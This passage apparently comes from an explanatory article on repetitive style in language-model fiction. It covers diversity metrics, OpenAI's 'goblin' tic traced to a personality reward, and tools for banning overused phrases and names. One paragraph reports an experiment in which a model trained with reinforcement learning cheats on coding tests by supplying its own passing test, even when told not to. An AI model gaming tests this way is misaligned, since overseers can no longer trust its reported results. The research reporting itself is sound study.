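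If preference tuning did spread "nuanced", familiarity was probably not the reason. The base model hardly ever used the word, and a preference for familiar text, which raises probabilities to a power above 1, would have made it rarer. Perhaps the raters thought such words sounded educated, like the "wow words" in Kenyan exam essays. The ornate images in models' fiction may have a similar explanation, since an image like a shattering jar of laughter is unfamiliar at first. A rater could easily like both familiar and impressive writing, and a story that satisfied both tastes would have a conventional plot and showy sentences.

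### More variety among the good stories

As mentioned earlier, tuned models can offer more variety than base models if bad answers don't count. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, by Shypula and colleagues, scores the difference between two stories like this:

d = V₁ · V₂ · (1 − S)

V₁ and V₂ are the quality of the two stories and S is their similarity, all from 0 to 1. Suppose a base model's stories each have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2. They score 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.07. If a tuned model's stories each have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7, they score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.19. The tuned model's score is more than twice as high, even though its stories are much more alike.

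Measured by similarity alone, stories that preference-tuned Llama models wrote from 100 r/WritingPrompts premises were less varied than the base models' stories by 4.58 standard deviations. When the measure also included quality, they were more varied by 1.53 standard deviations. They were also more varied than stories from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) versions, by 1.54, so the result doesn't depend only on the base models' incoherent stories.

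GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, judged both quality and similarity, and the formula multiplies by quality twice. If the judge favored ornate prose as much as the model judges in Ismayilzada and colleagues' experiment seemed to, tuned models would get credit for variety partly because of their style. Shypula and colleagues avoided this problem for computer programs by running the code to see whether it worked. Preference-tuned models again did better overall because more of their programs worked, but among working programs alone, they repeated themselves more than the SFT versions did.

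This is compatible with the sameness measured in fiction, because readers who see only finished stories by tuned models will still find them alike. The experiment also includes no human stories, so a tuned model could do better than its base model on this measure and still be far less varied than a group of people.

### Models that vary too much

A comparison with people can show too much variety as well as too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt coincide, which is the sum of the squared probabilities:

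C = Σ p²

For the four heroines, C is 0.30 before tuning (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) and 0.49 after. Dividing a model's C by the human C gives a ratio that is 1 when the model is as varied as people, above 1 when it is less varied and below 1 when it is more varied. If the human shares were the same as the model's shares before tuning, the tuned model's ratio would be 1.63.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, each model answered as a member of a particular demographic group. Three of the models gave answers that were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, both Gemma models were too uniform, but both Qwen models were too varied. Some of this extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs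 had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

The researchers then gave the models further supervised fine-tuning on human answers. After about 3,000 survey examples, all four models' typical ratios were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller amounts could do harm, as when the Qwen model that started near the human level rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. On the programming problems, training on human solutions moved models both above and below the human level closer to it.

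A theorem explains why enough data should work:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the human distribution of answers and q is the model's. If the divergence between them is 0.01, the chance that two answers coincide can't differ by more than 0.1 between the two distributions. A model that imitates the whole range of human answers closely enough must therefore also match their variety, so SFT doesn't inevitably cause collapse. The SFT stage that removed so much variety from Olmo's Think line used examples from only two teacher models, so a model that imitated them closely would have only the variety found in those two models' answers.

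The theorem does not cover what raters reward afterwards. Typicality bias could explain why the endings in Li and colleagues' experiment became much more alike during DPO, but not why most of the conflict had already gone. A direct test would be to subtract the typicality bonus from the reward, repeat the preference tuning and check whether the endings stayed more varied.

No one has yet measured Skobelev and colleagues' ratio for fiction. Two stories are almost never identical, but the version the researchers used for the programs measures average similarity instead of exact matches. Applying it to fiction would require many human stories written from each premise, and most premises have only one.

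## OpenAI's goblins: a habit traced to one reward

Juzek and Ward found that raters slightly prefer certain words, but couldn't show that this preference taught a model to use them. Outsiders can rarely check such a link. Hamilton and Mimno, for example, could search for the origin of Elias only in Olmo's public data. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes investigating its own models, which increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It traced the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality.

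### From two odd words to one reward

OpenAI first counted uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen both words a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

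A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many goblins, but the company doesn't give the starting rate. If that rate was one in 10,000 answers, most users would rarely have seen a goblin even after the rise. The figures didn't look especially alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI found that the creatures appeared mostly in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy had a standing instruction to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

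This doesn't prove that training was at fault. A model told to be playful might mention goblins without ever having been rewarded for it, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, so a difference in subject matter couldn't explain a difference in score.

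The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The company hasn't published the size of the advantage, but it needn't have been large. If 2% of Nerdy answers mention a goblin and those answers score 0.2 higher than the rest, the preference-tuning formula with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of a goblin by 7.4, so about 13% of answers end up with one.

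The reward was for playfulness, and an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, so it may have scored well for its overall tone rather than for the word itself. Replacing "little goblin" with "little fault" in finished answers and scoring them again would show how much the word contributed. Even if it contributed nothing, a reward for playfulness will produce more goblins if playful answers tend to contain them.

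### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the goblin mentions came from non-Nerdy answers, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy ones. The researchers tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. As an invented example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 2% to 10%, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1%.

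A model uses the same internal numbers for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely everywhere. The formula doesn't predict this because it gives a separate solution for each prompt. According to the formula, a reward that applies only with the Nerdy prompt should change only Nerdy answers.

The habit can also spread through reused answers, since developers often include a model's own output in the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

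1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin.
3. The model therefore produces the tic more often in later training samples.
4. Developers use some of those samples as examples for SFT.
5. The model learns from the examples and produces the tic even more readily.

OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were justified.

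The habit grows only if the reused answers mention goblins more often than the model's ordinary ones do. Otherwise, a model that imitated them perfectly would mention goblins no more often than before. Suppose 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of ordinary ones mention a goblin. If one training example in 20 is a Nerdy answer with the Nerdy prompt removed, about 0.6% of the examples will mention a goblin, six times the ordinary rate. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it assembled the data. It also reports no comparison between models trained with and without the reused answers, so how much the loop contributed to the increase is unknown.

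### A deliberate goblin habit

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately gave small models the goblin habit to see when it would spread. They had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 ordinary requests as a nerdy mentor who always mentions a goblin, and kept only the answers that mentioned one. For example, the mentor responds to a question about the time in Perth by first sharing ancient goblin wisdom about clocks.

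They fine-tuned models on these answers under various system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. They then counted goblins under the training prompt and under others. The table shows the results for persona prompts, with and without an earlier round of goblin training that had no system prompt.

| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
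|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone hardly spread the habit to other prompts. One persona prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and after training under it, mentions of goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. But when the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, persona training made the mentions more common under every kind of prompt.

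Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant, influences the other characters it plays, so training that changes the default changes them all. In 120 fine-tuned models, covering four habits and 15 system prompts, a habit tended to spread less if the model's internal response to the training prompt was further from the default before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for a small Llama model.

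The table supports the later steps of OpenAI's loop. Once reused answers have made goblins part of the default persona, more Nerdy training could spread them further. It's less clear why goblins first spread beyond the Nerdy persona, since after persona training alone, only 0.4% of answers elsewhere mentioned them. That would still be a fortyfold increase if the model had previously mentioned goblins in one answer in 10,000.

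OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more than SFT does. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model supply its own test and pass automatically. They trained it under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 42–55% under three others, including one that told it not to cheat. The habit spread without any reuse of the model's answers. However, cheating isn't a verbal tic, and under all four prompts, every problem mentioned the function that made cheating possible.

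The researchers also tested a way to contain a habit, by adding a penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no system prompt:

loss = task loss + KL(π_old ‖ π_new), measured without a system prompt

The task loss is the usual measure of how badly the model imitates its examples. The KL term is the same kind of distance that RLHF uses, but here it protects only the default persona. After goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts. With the KL penalty, the figures were 64.0% and 6.1%. Mixing in ordinary answers from the original model worked about equally well, and may be a simple precaution for developers who train a personality.

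### Too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If Nerdy still accounted for two thirds of goblin mentions, retiring it would have removed most of them without any change to the model. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words.

GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Withdrawing a reward doesn't undo a habit the model has already learned from SFT, because equal rewards for responses with and without the habit leave their starting ratio unchanged.

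Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for a unicorn made of text characters, he got a figure that looks more like a goblin, shown in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends to all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI also published a command that removes it.

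An instruction like this leaves the habit in the model and may not suppress it completely. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests and then instructed it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model with the same instruction accepted none. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure for goblins in Codex.

OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin counts for any later model either. Its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the September 2026 announcement of two cheaper models, has a section on collaboration style. Wu and colleagues describe a company note from the same month that uses side-by-side examples to show less stock terminology and awkward phrasing in these models. The examples illustrate OpenAI's aim, but they don't show how often tics still occur or whether the filtering worked.

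### What carries over to fiction

The goblins are the clearest case so far of a reward producing a verbal tic. The withdrawn GPT-4o update combined several changes, so it was hard to tell how much each contributed. With the goblins, OpenAI could point to one reward and track the words through training. It didn't report retraining a model without that reward, keeping everything else the same, which would be the strongest proof.

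The case is weak evidence of what ordinary raters like. The reward was for a personality that users had to choose, and OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model supplied the scores. A general preference for familiar wording would, if anything, have made goblins less common. The metaphors also appeared in chat, where a goblin is easy to notice. A held breath in a love scene is easy to miss, so the same kind of reward could make it more common for years before anyone counted it.

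A reward for fiction can increase or reduce repetition, depending on its design. In one experiment in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training Qwen3-4B to write stories with a reward based on a marking scheme raised its score for repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58. Some stories also acquired stray characters, such as a string of symbols in the middle of one opening sentence. The paper's proposed method, which compares stories in pairs, lowered the repetition score to 7.52.

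OpenAI compared answers to the same task, and a developer could do the same with fiction. They could take many stories written from one premise during training, separate those that contain "Elara" or a held breath from those that don't, and see which group scored higher. Outsiders could do something similar with Olmo's public preference pairs, including the rejected stories that Hamilton and Mimno left out.

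Filtering would be harder for fiction. Removing every example that mentions a goblin or an ogre would do little harm to a coding assistant, but it would also remove fairy tales from the data that teaches a model to write stories. OpenAI doesn't explain how its filter treated fairy tales. A filter for fiction would have to remove ogres used as metaphors for unrelated subjects while keeping those that are characters in a story.

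The habit's spread from Nerdy to other answers may also explain why characters sound alike. If training can't confine a playful style to one personality, it may not be able to confine it to one character either. A remark about "a little goblin in the accounts" would suit Daniel, who avoids the word "debt", but not Mara, who answers him with "Number, Daniel". Neither OpenAI nor Zhao and colleagues tested whether a habit learned for one speaker turns up in another speaker's lines within the same scene.

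## Banning overused phrases and names

OpenAI could withdraw the reward behind its models' goblin references because it controlled their training. Most people who write fiction with a chat model can't change its training, but they can list the phrases they are tired of and try to block them. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, provides tools for finding a model's overused phrases, blocking them as the model writes, and training it not to produce them.

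### What counts as overused

To decide what to ban, Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction from Reddit writing prompts. They then compared the frequency of each word or phrase with its frequency in human writing:

ρ = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

The phrase counts leave out small words, so "heart hammered against her ribs" counts as "heart hammered ribs". Google's Gemma 3 12B used that phrase 1,192 times as often as people do. The ratio was 731 for "voice trembling slightly", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 85,513 for the name "Elara".

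The ratio for "Elara" is so high mainly because people hardly ever write the name. The human frequencies for single words come from the software library *wordfreq*. According to its PyPI page, its larger lists include words that occur as rarely as once per 100 million words. If "Elara" is at that limit, Gemma wrote it about 855 times per million words. If people used the name twice as often, the ratio would halve, even with no change in Gemma's stories. Common words can't reach such a high ratio. If people use a word 100 times per million, the highest possible ratio is 10,000, and a model would have to write nothing but that word to reach it.

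The ratios also depend on which human text is used for comparison. Hamilton and Mimno compared Olmo with web fiction and found that it used "Elara" about 5,500 times as often. The library covers writing of all kinds, so part of the ratio for "shimmered" may reflect the difference between stories and other text. The ratios for phrases are fairer, because Paech and colleagues took the human frequencies from Reddit fiction and out-of-copyright books. Even so, modern idioms would look overused compared with the older books.

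Paech and colleagues compared 67 models and found that the models overused many of the same words. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of them, and "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 68.7%. But "containment" and "addendum" were on about three quarters of the word lists, perhaps because several prompts called for stories in the form of official reports. The researchers recommend that someone read a ban list before using it, which would catch words like these.

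### Going back to the start of the phrase

The crudest way to enforce a ban is to set a token's probability to zero, but many tokens are only pieces of words. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. Banning phrases this way does more damage, because a ban on "voice barely above a whisper" could remove "voice" from the whole story.

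Their program, the Antislop Sampler, waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. The model writes as usual while the program compares the text with the ban list.
2. When a banned phrase is complete, the program goes back to the phrase's first token.
3. It lowers the probability of that token at that point in the story.
4. It draws a token again, and the model continues from there.

The size of the reduction depends on a strength s between 0 and 1:

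p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s)

Suppose a story has reached "Mara said, her", and the model gives "voice" a probability of 0.6, "eyes" 0.25 and "hands" 0.15. It picks "voice" and goes on to "barely above a whisper", which is on the list. With s at 0.1, the program multiplies the 0.6 by 0.1, leaving 0.06. The three probabilities now add up to 0.46, so after rescaling, "voice" has a 13% chance, "eyes" 54% and "hands" 33%. With s at 0.2, "voice" would fall to about 1.5%. With s at 1, the multiplier is one ten-billionth, so the phrase is almost completely banned.

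The new choice may lead to another cliché. After "eyes", a model could easily write "never leaving his", since "eyes never leaving" was on 30% of the models' lists. The program would then have to go back again.

A weaker ban lets a phrase through when nothing else fits. Before each new draw, the program discards any token that is much less likely than the most likely one. In the paper's example, a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. With s at 0.2, the word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about 5% of that, so it is discarded under the example's 10% cut-off. The model then writes "tapestry", and the program stops flagging the word at that position. With s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories but allowed a phrase when the prompt demanded it three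 times. A novelist could therefore ban "one more thing" in general and still request it for a detective.

The program can also search for sentence patterns. It removed every "it's not X, it's Y" construction from a small Qwen model's output, which a list of fixed phrases could not do.

Going back to replace phrases slows the model down. With 1,000 patterns on the list, it produced 69% less text per second, and with 8,000 it produced 96% less. A chapter that normally takes a minute would take more than three minutes with the shorter list and 25 with the longer one. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since few people need such long lists. The program also needs the model's token probabilities, which someone using a chatbot through its website doesn't have.

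### Training the ban into the model

To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues developed a form of preference tuning called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). The sampler produces the training examples, so no person has to choose between answers. Each time it goes back, it records the story so far, the token that began the banned phrase, and several plausible replacements. In the paper's illustration, the story so far ends with "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the accepted ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

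FTPO adjusts logits, the raw scores that a model gives tokens before it turns them into probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

L = L_pref + λ₁ · L_target + λ₂ · L_nontarget

L_pref pushes the accepted tokens above the rejected one. For each accepted token, the penalty is log(1 + exp(m − Δ)), where Δ is its lead over the rejected token and m is the lead it needs, normally 2. If "Nadia" is 1 behind "Elara", the penalty is about 3.05. If "Nadia" is 1 ahead, the penalty is about 1.31 and has half the weight in the average that it would have if "Nadia" were still behind. The penalty stops counting at a lead of 2, so training doesn't keep pushing "Elara" down once the other names are far enough ahead.

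L_target penalises large changes to the logits of the accepted and rejected tokens, but not small ones. L_nontarget penalises any change to the logits of all the other tokens. Teaching the model to avoid "Elara" after "Princess" should therefore hardly affect the chance that it writes "of" there. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The limits are necessary because the banned tokens are often the ones the model is most likely to choose, and training it to avoid them takes a strong push. When the researchers effectively switched off the stopping point in L_pref, Gemma's quality score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100 and the model began repeating single words. Without L_target, the score fell to 39.7.

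The table compares FTPO with ordinary DPO on Gemma 3 12B. Both used the same examples, but DPO uses only one accepted token at a time. "Vocabulary" measures how varied the wording is, with the original model set at 100.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Patterns removed | Quality | Longform score | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
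| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed 83–92% of the patterns and never lowered the quality score by more than 1%. DPO removed 80–82%. Paech and colleagues report that it lowered quality by 6 to 15 points, though the scores in the table show a drop of 5 to 13. The sampler, at full strength, removed everything on the list and scored slightly above the original model. Token bans did worst, with a quality score of 28 at 8,000 patterns and text full of repetition and misspellings. FTPO is the best compromise for anyone who can retrain a model, since the retrained model needs no backtracking.

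DPO's poor results depend partly on β, the setting that keeps a model close to where it started. The researchers used 0.1 for the table. When they raised β to 1 in a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO lost less than 1% of its quality but removed only 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO was less effective on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed 66% of the patterns. That model was so easily damaged that the researchers trained only its final layer.

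Language models gave all the quality scores, GPT-5 for the main one and Claude Sonnet 4 for Longform. Five of GPT-5's six criteria concern faults such as bad spelling, inconsistent tense and repetition. A steady score therefore means that the training didn't break the prose, which was the main danger, but it is little evidence that readers would enjoy the stories more. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the test.

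The percentage removed also covers only the patterns on the original list, so it doesn't show whether the model picked up new ones. Their software can run a second round to look for these, but in the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list, that round adds nothing to the ban. Reassuringly, when they drew up a fresh list of overused words and phrases for an FTPO version of Gemma, it was closer to the human writers' lists than any other model's was.

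### From Tiber to Hemlock

It is easier to see what replaces a banned word when that word is a name. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most of the models were small, and several were variants of one another. In the main experiment, the models received five pictograms for each story, either as pictures or as a list of words, and had to include them in a given order.

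The researchers, from the University of Málaga, measured repetition by the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

SR = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a particular name, N is the number of named characters, and the sum covers all the names. If a set of stories has ten named characters, four called Elara, two called Leo and four with unique names, the score is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 16%. The score needs no list of suspicious names, so it works in any language.

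Mozo Quesada and colleagues split the score into collisions on old favourites (names given to at least 2% of the model's characters before any intervention) and collisions on other names. If a ban replaced the four Elaras with four Hemlocks and gave the two Leos different names, the score would be 12/90, or 13%, all of it from the new name Hemlock.

The simplest of several remedies compared was a prompt telling the model not to use its 20 most common names. Another used a reviewer model, with a database of earlier names, to request changes when a name had appeared too often. The average collision figures exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters, and their parts don't always add up to the totals because of rounding.

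| Remedy | Chance of a shared name | From old favourites | From other names | Real names in English stories | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 52% | 1× |
| Ban on 20 names | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% | 1.3× |
| Reviewer with database | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% | 2.8× |
| Speculative naming | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% | 3.3× |

When their favourite names were banned, the models overused new ones. Gemma 3 27B had called 68 characters Tiber, and after Tiber was banned, it called 44 Hemlock. Ministral switched from Elias to Veyra, and one version of Qwen switched from Elara to Zog. The share of real English names, which the researchers checked against American birth records, fell from 52% to 20%, and in German the share fell from 43% to 9%.

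Llama had the worst result. It had given characters proper names in only 12% of its stories, but when given a list of names to avoid, it called 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. The ban itself seems to have prompted the model to name its characters.

Ban lists cut the chance of a shared name by more than three quarters, from 7.3% to 1.6%, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that they displace repetition without removing it. Displacement cancelled only part of the gain, and the loss of ordinary names may be the bigger drawback.

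They also report displacement in an FTPO version of Gemma 3 27B, though the evidence is weaker. The chance of a shared name was 4.4%, about half the 9.1% for ordinary Gemma. "Elara" dropped out of the three most common names, and the only new name among them was "Flora", with 15 characters. The number of characters named "Tiber" fell from 68 to 47, while the number named "Elias" barely changed.

### Choosing the names last

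In speculative naming, the researchers' own method, the model first writes the whole story with placeholders such as CHAR_1. It then suggests five sets of names with a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. A program scores each name by its share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is higher. The program then chooses a set, puts the names into the story and updates its counts.

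In the strict version, the program takes the likeliest set in which every name scores below 2%. If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest total. A softer version draws a set at random with these weights:

weight = p · exp(−λ · s)

Here p is the probability the model stated, s is the total score of the names in the set, and λ sets how strongly the program avoids repetition. Suppose the model gives "Elara and Leo" a probability of 0.4 and "Ruth and Tom" 0.3. If Elara and Leo make up 26% of earlier characters and Ruth and Tom 1%, then with λ at 10 the weights are about 0.03 and 0.27, so the program is nine times as likely to choose Ruth and Tom. The strict version would reject Elara outright.

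The strict version reduced the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on counting names, since the chance fell to 0.8% even with λ set to zero, which makes the program ignore its counts. Without the counts, though, a favourite name can persist indefinitely. In one run with λ at zero, a Qwen model named 9–12% of its characters Elara through all 209 stories, and only the versions that used the counts eliminated the name.

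The 0.4% is also low partly because Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted full names, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne were different people. Readers would surely still notice the repeated first name. About 40% of the names under speculative naming had two parts, compared with 3–5% normally. When the team counted only first names, the strict version scored 1.0%, barely better than the reviewer with the database at 1.08%.

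It is unclear whether readers prefer the results. Three people, including the first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. They found the strict version's names more natural in six comparisons with ordinary stories, less natural in two and equal in four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged the ordinary story more creative in seven of the ten comparisons where they had a preference, which could also be due to chance.

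Speculative naming makes more sense for a company that generates thousands of stories than for someone writing a single novel, who could more easily think of a name. The company could also fill the placeholders at random from a birth register, a cheaper remedy that the Málaga researchers didn't test. The names would all be real, though some would suit the story badly.

### Asking a model to avoid words

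Most writers can only change the prompt, and a vague request does little. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid clichéd names without listing any, repetition rose slightly in 13 of them, though the average change could be due to chance. Listing specific words works better, but how much better depends on the model and how strongly it favours those words.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested how well models avoid forbidden words using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They gave two open models 194 Italian cards. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words on 34% of the cards when it wasn't told about them and on 91% when it was instructed to avoid them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b avoided them on 97% when it reasoned before answering and on 72% when it didn't. With reasoning, it only slipped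 by using related forms of the forbidden words, much like writing "whispering" when "whisper" is banned.

Candussio and colleagues also tried a program that goes back and replaces forbidden words, much as the Antislop Sampler does. Another model could then guess what Gemma was describing more easily than when Gemma had only been given instructions. They suggest that a model given a list of prohibitions becomes too cautious and writes vaguer descriptions. If the same happens in fiction, a long ban list in a prompt could make the prose blander, but descriptions of up to 30 words are poor evidence about chapters.

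A ban fails more often when the model was already likely to use the word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small Qwen model 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, such as the missing word in "Spill the ___", and told it not to use that word. The model used the banned word in 5% of its answers when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

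In 27% of the prompts where the ban failed, the instruction had made the word more likely. The same happened in 13% of the prompts where the ban worked. Naming a word can therefore backfire, but this isn't the usual reason bans fail. Avoiding a word in this test is also harder than avoiding a phrase in most fiction, because the model had to answer in one word and the natural one was forbidden, whereas a story can show a character's fear in many ways besides having her hold her breath.

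A ban is more likely to fail in a long text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) told four models to write essays without em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none. The ban cut DeepSeek V3's rate from 8.7 to 1.6 per 1,000 words and GPT-4.1's from 11.5 to 3.9. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words instead of 1,000, GPT-4.1's rate under the ban rose to 7.0. Newer models evidently follow such instructions better, at least for a punctuation mark that is easy to replace.

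A model can also obey a ban on particular words and keep the style the ban was meant to remove. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes Lita, a companion chatbot whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed words to avoid. The paper reports that those words were 9 to 15 times rarer in Lita's messages than in texts it wrote without the ban. But words connected with sound still appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita sent unprompted, compared with 3.5% of the users' messages. Lita's messages were about twice as long, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

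Prompts can create tics as well. The instructions for Lita's diary-like entries offered two openings as examples, and 99.5% of the 184 entries began with one of them. A writer who gives the model a favourite opening line as an example of good prose may see it again in every chapter.

AI companies also use ban lists, as OpenAI did with goblins. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that Anthropic had told Claude Fable 5.1 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The same prompt contains a sample reply about an axolotl on a skateboard, and Willison wonders whether Claude will now mention axolotls slightly more often.

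Bans on overused phrases may be temporary. According to O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, an earlier Claude prompt warned against "hackneyed imagery" in poems, but the warning was gone from the Claude 4 prompt, probably because training had made it unnecessary.

Ban lists also go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) scored current models on 16 kinds of well-known marker, including "delve", "tapestry" and "not X but Y". The typical model used six of the 16 no more often than humans did in any type of writing where the benchmark scored them. A writer who copies an old list from the internet may ban words that the model no longer overuses and miss its newer habits.

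### The same scene without the stock phrases

Here is Mara and Daniel's reconciliation again, without the held breath, the thing that shifted or the "never about this, about that" construction:

> "You were trying to protect us," Mara said. "Most people would have told someone."
>
> Daniel looked up from the accounts. "Most people would have left. You're still here."
>
> "I wanted you to trust me."
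>
> "I do," he said. "More than anyone."

This is less irritating to read and would probably pass any list of banned phrases. But the two characters could still swap lines, and they still compliment each other instead of quarrelling, because banning "remarkable" removes one word of praise without giving Mara a reason to be angry.

The same limit applies to flattery in chat. Claude Sonnet 4's instructions barred it from beginning a reply by calling a question or idea "good", "great" or "fascinating". The rule addresses a tic many users disliked, but a model can follow it and still tell a novelist that a dull chapter needs no changes.

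A ban list could make the characters more alike, because it normally applies to all of them. If a writer bans "rather" because the model overuses it, Daniel loses one of the words that distinguish him from Mara. A program that checks the text as the model writes could in principle use a separate list for each speaker, banning "rather" for Mara but allowing it for Daniel. That might help with vocabulary, but it wouldn't make Daniel evade a question, for example by offering to cook eggs when Mara asks about the money.

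Some habits of description are also too general to ban with a list of phrases. In StoryScope, Russell and colleagues found that 81% of the models' stories conveyed emotion mainly through physical sensations, compared with 38% of the human ones. Only 8% of the models' stories named feelings directly, compared with 29% of the human ones. A model that can't write "heart hammered against her ribs" may turn to a tight throat or cold hands. This would be like replacing Tiber with Hemlock, though no one has yet measured it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict a similar effect for single words, where banning "shimmer" would lead to more uses of "glimmer".

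Plots change even less, as StoryScope's test with rewritten clichés showed. In the Málaga experiment, the softer version of speculative naming lowered the average similarity between a model's stories by only 0.013, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The five pictograms lowered it more, from 0.312 in extra runs without them to 0.271. In the runs without pictograms, telling the models to avoid clichéd names lowered it only to 0.309.

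## Retraining models for variety and on published books

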